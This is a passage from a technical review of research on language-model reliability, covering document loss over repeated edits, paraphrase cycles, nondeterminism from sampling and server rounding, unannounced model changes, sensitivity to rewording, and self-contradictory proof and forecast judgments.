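On average, the 19 models lost about half the document. A short test would have predicted these results poorly, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than a point apart after one round trip but almost 16 points apart after ten. Of the 52 domains, Python code was the only one in which most models finished with at least 98 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 domains. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, repetitive and heavily structured files survived better than ordinary prose, and edits that split, merged or classified material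 did more harm than local changes.

### Sudden losses behind a smooth average

Individual documents often came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, although the averages fall a little with each trip. Laban and colleagues attribute 81 per cent of the total damage to these sudden losses for GPT-5.4, and between 83 and 97 per cent for the other models. However, 45 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs had no such loss. The stronger models had them in fewer runs and later on, so finding no errors in the first few edits gives little assurance about the tenth.

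The average also falls more slowly than the first round trip would suggest. Under the simplest formula for decay with length, in which every round trip keeps the same share of what is left, GPT-5.4 would have ended with

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

or 56 per cent. It ended with 71.5. That looks like good news about long tasks, but there are at least two explanations that involve no improvement in the model's editing.

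Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so runs of ten round trips repeated some of them. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on one environment from each of 50 domains. Some runs cycled through all the edits, and others repeated a single edit and its inverse ten times. With varied edits, GPT-5.4's score fell from 94.7 after one round trip to 66.9 after ten. With one repeated edit, it fell only from 94.0 to 87.1, so the nine repeats together lowered the score about as much as the first round trip had. A repeated edit apparently does less harm than a new one, and Laban and colleagues expect that ten different pairs would have made the main scores lower.

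The other explanation is that some documents are harder than others. Suppose that half the documents lose nothing, while the other half keep 88.6 per cent at every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3 per cent. If every document kept 94.3 per cent each time, the average after ten would be about 56. Instead, the hard documents are down to about 30 per cent and the average is about 65, even though no document's rate of loss has changed. Domains in DELEGATE-52 differ enough for this to be part of the explanation.

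The losses continued throughout an extended run of 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 lost 13.5 points between the 10th and the 50th interaction and another 7.5 between the 50th and the 100th, ending at 58.7. Its score showed no sign of levelling off, even though the edits had repeated many times by then, whereas the drift in style that Dongre and colleagues measured in short conversations stayed around one level.

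### Longer documents, irrelevant files and basic tools

Longer documents degraded more. Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same material at different lengths, in five domains. At 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3 after one round trip to 91.4 after ten, and at 10,000 tokens it fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten, and they say this effect "snowballs".

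These numbers don't establish that early damage causes later damage. If every round trip lowered the score by an extra 0.7 points, the gap after ten would be about 7 points, which is more than was observed. The gap could therefore have widened just because the same loss recurred. Other parts of the data do offer some direct evidence of cascading error. In a sample of editing steps judged by GPT-5.4, about 8 per cent of the lowest-scoring steps had instructions that the model could no longer carry out, because earlier errors had spoiled the material those instructions referred to.

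The irrelevant files lowered scores only slightly at first, but more later. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after one round trip and 6.3 points higher after ten. The three older GPT models in the same test had final scores 2.8 to 8.4 points higher without the files.

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models commands to read files, write files and run code, and all four finished with lower scores than they had without tools, by about 6 points on average and by 3 for GPT-5.4. A program can move a row of a table without retyping the rest, but the models often wrote out entire files instead. GPT-4.1 used code for about 10 per cent of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45 per cent. With tools, the models also had to process two to five times as much input. Laban explained to VentureBeat that models cannot yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and he recommended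 narrow tools made for one format, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

This experiment provides little evidence about well-built editing systems. Its basic setup lacked a command, common in coding agents, that replaces one passage and leaves the rest unchanged, although a model could have written code to do this. In a May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the Microsoft Research team calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and points out that commercial products can reduce the damage with checking loops and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of the reduction.

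In *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 tasks on files in their native formats, editing agents performed substantially worse when they had to keep track of more steps and preserve more of a document's structure. This held across the combinations of model and agent software tested, so better models and software had not removed the problem by July 2026. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts a check between the model and the saved file. A model turns the user's instruction into a contract that limits what the edit may change and applies to only one version of the document. The system then saves either the exact version it previewed or nothing. In 144 trials on projects in LaTeX, a typesetting language, none of the faults the researchers planted reached the saved files. However, planted faults are easier to catch than a model's own mistakes, because a change can stay within its permitted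 area and still be wrong.

### From missing content to altered content

A document can lose points because something has gone missing or because something in it is now false. Laban and colleagues separated the two by counting elements, such as the entries in a ledger. If the original has $n_{\text{ref}}$ elements, the returned version $n_{\text{gen}}$, and the score is *s* (here as a fraction of 1), then

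$$c = \min\!\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right), \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - c, \qquad \text{alteration} = c - s$$

Suppose a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 entries and a score of 0.7. Deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and alteration for 0.2. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73 per cent of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The stronger models did much less damage overall, but a larger share of it was alteration, which a reader is likely to miss because wrong amounts, unlike missing entries, don't make a ledger visibly shorter.

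The size of this shift is uncertain because the formula counts the whole loss as alteration when a model drops one entry and invents another, leaving the number of entries unchanged. When Laban and colleagues labelled individual failures, deletions made up 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43 per cent for GPT-4o, a difference in the same direction but much smaller.

### What the scores leave out

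The round-trip method scores only the returned document, so a low score doesn't show whether the edit or its inverse went wrong. A high score can hide a half-finished edit, which is often easier to undo. In the sample that GPT-5.4 judged, the models had only partly carried out about one instruction in six, so the published scores may be somewhat too high. The method also needs edits with an exact inverse, which rules out requests such as "make this clearer", and it doesn't cover users who spot a mistake and ask for a correction. There is no human baseline either.

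The scores are also becoming outdated as models improve. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7 per cent, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5 per cent. Laban told VentureBeat that if this continued, models would soon reach the top of the scale. The strongest systems in the experiment date from early 2026, and their successors have probably improved on them. Better scores on documents of a few thousand tokens would still not show how well the same models handle a file fifty times as long.

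### Repeated paraphrase and translation

DELEGATE-52 shows how much of a document survives, but not whether the text wanders at random or moves towards something. Experiments that apply one operation over and over are better suited to that question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds:

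$$T_{n+1} = P(T_n)$$

where *P* is the model's act of paraphrasing. With so many ways to word a sentence, one might expect each version to be further from the first. Instead the texts fell into a cycle of two. In one example, GPT-4o-mini rewrote a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate. Round seven has "safeguard", "prevent" and "dominating", round eight has "protection", "stop" and "overpowering", and round nine goes back to the words of round seven.

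Wang and colleagues measured this two-step cycle by comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier and calculating the share of characters that differed. They averaged that share over the run and subtracted it from 1, so a perfect cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. On longer passages, repeated polishing scored 0.86 and translation back and forth scored 0.87. Switching between four models or four prompts did not break the cycle. The texts also became steadily more predictable, even for a model that had not written them, which suggests they were moving towards wordings to which many models assign high probability.

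Wang and colleagues' procedure encouraged convergence, because each round generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which favours typical wording. The versions differed more at higher temperatures, and the models dated from 2024 or earlier. Still, the result fits DELEGATE-52, where repeating a single edit and its inverse continued to damage the text, but much more slowly after the first round trip. Repeating one operation seems to bring a text towards a form that the operation changes less, whereas a series of different operations keeps causing new kinds of damage. Wording can converge without any loss of facts, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve more of the meaning.

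Errors can also pass between documents. In *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), a model wrote news-like articles with earlier generated articles among its sources. The researchers made the false account in those sources less specific and left the correct one unchanged. In some cases the next article changed, so the removed detail had contributed to the error, but other errors still appeared. All of this happens in models whose weights stay fixed, unlike model collapse, in which a new model gets worse because it was trained on the output of older ones.

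## Different answers to the same question on different occasions

Kalai and colleagues asked one model for the same person's birthday three times and got three different dates, without a long conversation, an objection or an edited document to explain the change. A model's answer can differ in a new conversation because sampling produced different tokens, because the server's arithmetic varied slightly, or because the company replaced the model or its hidden instructions. A user can't tell from one changed answer which of these caused it.

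### Sampling

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Two independent runs disagree if the first draws "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse:

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

If a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, two people who ask it that question will get opposite answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 42 per cent when *p* is 0.7, peaks at 50 per cent when *p* is 0.5, and falls to about 2 per cent when *p* is 0.99.

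A lower temperature reduces the disagreement. At temperature τ, the probability of "yes" becomes

$$\frac{0.7^{1/\tau}}{0.7^{1/\tau} + 0.3^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" is 0.84, and two runs disagree 26 per cent of the time. At 0.1, they disagree about four times in 10,000. The network's raw scores are the same at every temperature, so a low setting only hides how much weight the model gives to "no".

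*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on AI agents by running each of 20 questions five times and counting the different sequences of actions. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average number of sequences per question from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each model's accuracy was the same at both settings. Some newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, reject requests to set the temperature, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026).

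Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences even at temperature 0, where sampling should play no part.

### Rounding on a shared server

With the temperature set to zero, a model uses greedy decoding, which should produce the same text every time. It often doesn't, because computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A model's scores depend on a huge number of such sums. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

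Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that the order of addition changes mainly because a server handles requests from many users together, in batches of varying size. The software divides up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between users. A common explanation had been that the many processors on a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. The paper argues that this is not the main cause, since a chip given exactly the same batch normally produces exactly the same numbers.

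To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of the city, so different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different claim. When the researchers rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The repeatable version was slower in a separate test with a smaller model, taking 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26.

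The hardware a model runs on can also change its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results at temperature zero differed between combinations, and they varied more for reasoning models than for others. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly eliminated the variation.

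Rounding has little effect on answers to which the model gives a high probability. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it hardly changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. Many of the resulting differences in output are harmless. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) ran coding prompts 50 times each at temperature zero, and the Claude 4.5 models wrote between 3 and 21 different versions of a file. Within each set of 50, every version had the same result on the study's main measure. Other differences affect whether the answer is right. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that repeated runs at temperature zero gave both right and wrong answers in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases.

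### A different model under the same name

A product can keep its name when the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on its August updates, uses the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" for two models in use at once, a new one in ChatGPT and the July version in the coding product Codex. It also reports that two earlier updates to GPT-5.5 Instant raised the share of replies that broke no rule on difficult prompts involving gore, from 60.4 per cent to 79.7 per cent after the May update and 82.7 per cent after the June one.

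The best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first published results, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, appeared to show that GPT-4 had become much worse at identifying primes. It correctly labelled 97.6 per cent of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4 per cent in June.

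Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that Chen and colleagues' original test contained only primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", and neither was good at distinguishing primes from composites. The test had therefore measured a real change in behaviour but not a loss of ability. In the revised paper, which includes composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84 to 51 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the June version responding less to instructions to reason step by step.

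Those versions had different dates, and users could know that they differed. To look for unannounced changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 access points through which developers use models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Rounding makes these readings fluctuate, so the researchers compared averages over two neighbouring periods of 24 readings:

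$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens compared. The researchers reported a change only when *S* exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or about one for every 14 months of service. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host because anyone can download the weights. None appeared at OpenAI's 19 access points. The method can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse, since new hardware or software can also shift the probabilities. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier cases, two hosting companies declined to give details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

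A company can also change a model's behaviour by editing its standing instructions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, in April 2026, the company added a line to its coding product's instructions telling the model to keep most final replies to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran broader tests with individual lines removed, and found in one evaluation that the new line had lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by 3 per cent. The company withdrew the line after four days. Two other changes had also affected the product since March, and Anthropic says the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

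Many answers stay the same for weeks. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) tracked which brands a model named in reply to repeated questions. For 183 pairs of brand and question, the model had named the brand in all or none of twelve earlier answers. In a later check, 178 of these pairs were unchanged and none had reversed completely. Most of the change was among brands that the model had named only some of the time.

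### Rewording the question

To separate the effects of wording and sampling, Faghih and colleagues gave four models several equivalent wordings of each question and drew five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when it was different.

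Models with the same average score can differ in how consistently they answer a question when it is reworded. Let $A_q$ be the share of wordings of question *q* that a model answers correctly. The chance that it answers *k* randomly chosen wordings all correctly is $A_q^k$, averaged over the questions. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none, while another answers every question correctly in 80 per cent of its wordings. Both average 80 per cent, but the first model gets five wordings all right 80 per cent of the time and the second only 33 per cent, since $0.8^5$ is about 0.33.

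Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, applied the strictest version of this test to eight open models of modest size. They rewrote each problem in about 20 ways on average, such as by making it more polite, adding a character or reordering the text. Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of the original problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, but solved every version of only 38.2 per cent of them.

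The drop is less dramatic than it looks, because a single failure in any version counts against the model. If every rewording had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of spoiling a correct answer, 20 of them would be enough to produce it:

$$0.934 \times 0.956^{20} \approx 0.38$$

Some of those failures may not come from the wording. Thakur and colleagues ran each version once at temperature zero and assumed the results had no random variation, which the evidence on rounding contradicts. They also relied on a language model to check that each rewording kept the correct answer. When they used other models to write, check and grade the versions, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9 per cent to between 34 and 36 per cent, which is still a large effect.

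Reversing a question is a harder test than paraphrasing it. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool would be a wise choice, then asked in ways that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", such as whether it would be unwise. A model that usually answers "no" will look cautious on the first question and bold on the second. If *c* is the model's real caution and *b* the effect of its preference for one answer, then

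$$c_{\text{wise}} = c + b, \qquad c_{\text{unwise}} = c - b$$

and the average of the two measurements gives *c*. Seven models leaned the same way under all three reversed wordings, while four switched sides under all three. With five ordinary paraphrases that kept the direction of the question, at least 15 of the 16 stayed on the cautious side each time.

Other studies have found that overall results can stay the same when prompts are reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on 262 pairs of original and paraphrased prompts and found no reliable shift in their overall pattern of decisions. However, individual answers can change in opposite directions without changing the overall pattern. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a political questionnaire of 62 items. Average answers to the two versions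 correlated at 0.92 to 0.94, but an individual model's measured position could change substantially.

### Repeatable answers and stable judgments

Making a model's output repeatable does not make its judgment stable. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 when a question has one wording and 0.48 when it has another. If the temperature is zero and rounding differences are controlled, it will always answer "yes" to the first wording and "no" to the second. Someone who tests only one wording will see perfect consistency and miss the reversal.

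At a temperature of 1, the same model gives conflicting answers about half the time, whether or not the wording changes. These answers are less repeatable, but they show more accurately that the model has almost no preference. Taking a majority vote over many samples would again produce a fixed "yes" to one wording and a fixed "no" to the other, because the vote picks the more probable answer to each. Testing for a stable judgment therefore requires both different wordings and repeated runs, even before checking whether the model's answers to separate questions contradict each other.

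Answers can also become both more repeatable and worse. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers had Grok 4 score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning more approval. In October 2025, the web version gave scores from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, with no documented version change, it gave scores between 70 and 75. The average from the developer interface was 24.8 on both occasions, which suggests that the web product's configuration had changed.

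## Contradictions between a model's separate judgments

A model can answer each of two questions the same way every time and still contradict itself. Suppose it always gives a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and, in separate conversations, always gives a 50 per cent chance of no rain tomorrow. Someone would have to compare the two answers to notice the contradiction.

### Why separate answers need not fit together

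A model's probabilities for text are coherent in one sense. After any context, the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1. But "70 per cent" after the question about rain and "50 per cent" after the question about dry weather are continuations of two different contexts, and the chain rule allows both to be very likely. It puts no condition on what the answers claim about the weather. If $f(A)$ is the probability that a forecaster states for an event *A*, coherence about the world also requires

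$$f(A) + f(\text{not } A) = 1$$

and a model meets this condition only as far as its training has taught it to. Putting both questions in one context can help, since the second answer can then depend on the first, but the arithmetic of text generation doesn't force the two to agree.

Turning the probabilities into prices shows what is wrong with them. Suppose the model will pay 0.70 dollars for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it rains, and 0.50 dollars for a ticket worth 1 dollar if it doesn't. A bettor sells it both tickets for 1.20 dollars. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out 1 dollar and keeps

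$$0.70 + 0.50 - 1 = 0.20$$

dollars whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead. None of this takes any knowledge of the weather, and the gain measures only how badly the two probabilities fit each other. If the real chance of rain is 70 per cent, the model's first answer was right and only the second was wrong.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tests a similar relation with plain answers. The researchers asked each model a question and its negated version separately, then counted how often the answer changed when the original answer was correct. In an invented example, a model that answers "Paris" when asked which city is the capital of France should name another city when asked which is not. Both open and commercial models struggled with such pairs. In six open models, the more confident the original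 answer was, the less often it changed. High confidence usually makes an answer less sensitive to small changes in wording, which makes a contradiction more likely when the change is a negation.

### Proof steps that a model writes and then rejects

Arkoudas and Batzoglou's machine-checked logic benchmark, ProofGrid, includes a part in which models were given 300 hard problems. Many were puzzles stated as logic problems, such as showing that three colours are not enough for a certain network. The models wrote their proofs in a minimal notation in which each step states a formula and names the earlier formulas it follows from.

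Some of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which doesn't follow, since A16 could be true and A15 false. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Another premise in the problem, "if not A4 then not A10", would have justified that step, so the model may have confused the two. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found many other errors that such confusion would not easily explain.

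They then picked one invalid step from each proof by nine leading models that contained any. They asked the model that had written the step whether the step's conclusion followed, and how hard this was to judge, from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard). The models rejected all 928 steps and gave suitable counterexamples. Nobody had objected to the proofs, so the models were not reversing themselves under pressure.

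| Model | Invalid steps shown, one per proof | Share of its 300 proofs | Mean difficulty rating | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 1.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 114 | 38% | 1.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 1.73 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 1.71 | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 1.20 | 0.53 |
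| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 1.74 | 0.62 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou don't report showing the models any valid steps from the same proofs, which would have been an obvious control. A model that rejected everything would also have scored 100 per cent. The counterexamples make that explanation unlikely, because a model that rejected steps indiscriminately would not produce correct ones. In a separate task, the same nine models judged 300 finished proofs in this notation and scored between 79 and 98 per cent. Rejecting every proof would have scored only 18 per cent, since 247 were correct. It is still unknown how often a model would reject its own valid steps, which would also be a contradiction.

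Another difficulty is that the steps were chosen because they were wrong. A model that makes random slips will usually get the same question right the second time, even if the context has no effect. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that the models made a logical error on between 0.9 per cent (GPT-5.2) and 4 per cent (GPT-5) of their proof lines. At those rates, they would have accepted about 26 of the 928 steps when judging them singly. They accepted none, so judging a step in isolation seems easier. For GPT-5.2 alone, though, the expected number of errors is only about 0.5, so its perfect record is weak evidence.

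Isolating a step removes the surrounding proof and also lets the model devote a whole reply to that step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou emphasise the first change, arguing that a conventional program can run a subroutine without interference from the rest of its data, whereas in a transformer every earlier token can affect the result. When they planted errors in 53 finished proofs, the nine models found the faulty step in only 52 to 91 per cent of them. These results fit their account, but the models also had dozens of other steps to check, so divided effort could explain the misses equally well.

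Models also make bad steps when the notation is familiar. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, gave ten reasoning models 200 proof problems in ordinary mathematical language, and the best model solved just under 60 per cent. A judge model classified the errors, which included invalid single steps. An example of such a step is subtracting one inequality from another, which would turn 1 < 2 and 1 < 5 into the false claim 0 < −3.

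### An index of epistemic stability

Arkoudas and Batzoglou also propose a general measure of how well a model's judgments fit together. It compares two sets of judgments by the same model, $D_1$ and $D_2$. In this case $D_2$ holds the model's 300 proofs, and $D_1$ holds its verdicts on individual steps. A proof conflicts with the verdicts if the model has rejected at least one of its steps. The share of conflicting proofs is

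$$r = \frac{|\{\,j' \in D_2 : \text{some } j \in D_1 \text{ rules out } j'\,\}|}{|D_2|}$$

The simplest index would be $1 - r$. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use a curved version that penalises small amounts of conflict more heavily:

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + \gamma r)}{\log(1 + \gamma)}, \qquad \gamma = 5$$

The index is 1 if no proof conflicts with the verdicts and 0 if every proof does. For GPT-5.2, *r* is 58/300, or about 0.19, so the index is 0.62.

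The curve makes the scores easy to misread, and even Arkoudas and Batzoglou misread them. GPT-5.2's score of 0.62 means that a random proof has a 19 per cent chance of conflicting with the model's own verdicts, not nearly 40 per cent as they state. A proof is more likely than not to conflict for only two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, though they claim this for more than half.

The index also depends on which judgments it includes. Counting only incorrect proofs lowers GPT-5.2's score from 0.62 to 0.38 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.61 to 0.14, which widens the gap between them from 0.01 to 0.24. Working backwards through the formula implies that about 41 per cent of GPT-5.2's incorrect proofs and 73 per cent of Gemini's contained a step that the model itself would reject. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty notation. The main scores may also be too high, because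 the definition calls for a verdict on every step, and any valid step that a model rejected would add to the conflicts.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same kind of step

Models can also contradict themselves when they only judge proofs. In another ProofGrid task, they checked 300 proofs in a stricter notation with named rules. GPT-5 objected when one proof went straight from "not (not-A and C)" to "A or not-C", because the rule being applied yields "not-not-A or not-C" and removing the double negation takes a separate step. But it accepted another proof's move from "not (not-B and A)" to "B or not-A", which skips the same step. It also rejected an assumption that contained no formula but accepted an equally malformed one elsewhere.

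In those examples, GPT-5 wrongly accepted the step. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected a step that used a rule requiring two "complementary" formulas, which the instructions defined as formulas where either one is the negation of the other. It said that not-B does not complement not-not-B, yet it accepted C as the complement of not-C. Arkoudas and Batzoglou present these as examples and give no rate. Without repeated verdicts on the same proofs, we also can't tell whether the surrounding proof affected the judgment or the error was due to chance.

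Some contradictions occurred within a single reply. The model had to give a verdict and, if the proof was wrong, describe the first error. GPT-4.1 marked a correct proof as incorrect, then used the error description to check the suspect line and several others, found them valid, and concluded that there was no error. Grok 4 wrote a page-long error description that ended by saying the proof was probably correct. The required format puts the verdict before the description, so a model that fills in the fields in order gives its verdict before checking the proof. In ordinary prose it could then retract the verdict, but here the program processing the reply still reads "incorrect".

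These muddled reports tend to be long. DeepSeek-V3's descriptions averaged 281 characters when it was right about an error and 424 when it rejected a correct proof. Newer models contradicted their own reports much less often.

### Gaps between writing and judging

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, compared what models write with what they accept across 491 concepts, many from medicine and finance. They had each of ten models produce something to a specification and then asked the same model whether the result met it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to solve its own question. Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the rate of agreement *C* for the rate expected by chance, $p_{\text{ch}}$:

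$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p_{\text{ch}}}{1 - p_{\text{ch}}}$$

Scores are corrected for chance. On a yes-or-no test, where chance agreement is 50 per cent, 80 per cent agreement gives a score of 0.6. The models averaged 0.89 when they had to recognise their own valid example of a concept, but 0.60 when they had to approve their own list of examples. On the "none of the above" test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13. Random sampling explains only a little of this inconsistency. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 cases five times each, 92 per cent of the runs matched the most common result.

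A low score doesn't show which of the two outputs was wrong. If the model made a mistake in the rewriting, so that one of the old options was still correct, it was right not to choose "none of the above". A high score can also mislead, since a model that tends to answer yes will approve its own work whether or not it is good.

Some differences between how well a model writes answers and how well it judges them are not contradictions. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, it is easier to check that a route visits every point of a network exactly once than to find such a route. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to tell correct answers from incorrect ones while giving the correct ones a very low probability. The size of the measured gap also depends on which wrong answers the researchers choose. For example,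 a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France more easily than "London" (*The Future of Facts*, 2026).

A model can give an answer a low probability and still judge it correct. If someone asks for the name of any American state, for example, a model may give "Wyoming" a probability of 1 per cent and rightly accept it as correct. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for such preferences among good answers. A conflict arises when a model gives a high probability to an answer that it judges incorrect, and the paper reports that even frontier models sometimes do this. Training models' ability to generate answers together with their ability to judge them raised the correlation between the two by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method.

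Progress in producing answers doesn't guarantee equal progress in judging them. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to validate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them, but o3 validated answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro even though Gemini was better at producing them. In ProofGrid, GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5.2 at completing proofs with missing parts. But when the two models checked 50 long proofs, GPT-5.4 was right about 44 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 64 per cent, though each figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

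### Consistency tests for forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast for accuracy until the event has happened, but its fit with other forecasts is open to testing at once. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) extended the betting argument to more complicated sets of questions. For two events *P* and *Q*, the probabilities should satisfy

$$f(P \text{ and } Q) = f(P)\, f(Q \mid P)$$

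Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 for *P*, 0.5 for *Q* if *P* happens, and 0.4 for both. The product of the first two is only 0.25. The method imagines an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from mismatched prices, replacing all three numbers with ones that fit together, in this case 0.5469, 0.5858 and 0.3204. Now score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If both events occur, the arbitrageur beats the forecaster by

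$$\ln\frac{0.5469}{0.5} + \ln\frac{0.5858}{0.5} + \ln\frac{0.3204}{0.4} \approx 0.026$$

and the margin is the same if only *P* occurs or if *P* doesn't. This guaranteed gain measures the inconsistency. It is zero for coherent forecasts and grows as they fit together less well, so researchers can use one scale for many kinds of logical relation.

The problem persists in recent systems. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026) reports that forecasting systems commonly break basic rules of probability when they receive related questions one at a time. In its example, a candidate who wins an election by at least 5 per cent of the vote has also won by at least 1 per cent, so the larger margin can't be more probable.

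*OptimismBench* (July 2026) reports results for two kinds of test. The first checks the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The second uses "dose-response" questions to check whether a model's probability moves the right way as some factor gets stronger. The table gives the percentage of failures in English.

| Model | Conjunction errors | Dose-response reversals |
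|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 29.3 |
| Mistral Large | 10 | 27.8 |

The three models with no conjunction errors still reversed the expected order on about three in ten of the other items. They may have avoided conjunction errors because the conjunction rule is a famous textbook example, so a model can learn to recognise questions about it. The dose-response result needs more caution, because whether more of something makes an outcome more likely depends on how the world works as well as on the axioms of probability. Across ten languages and three models, the reversal rate ranged from 26 to 47 per cent.

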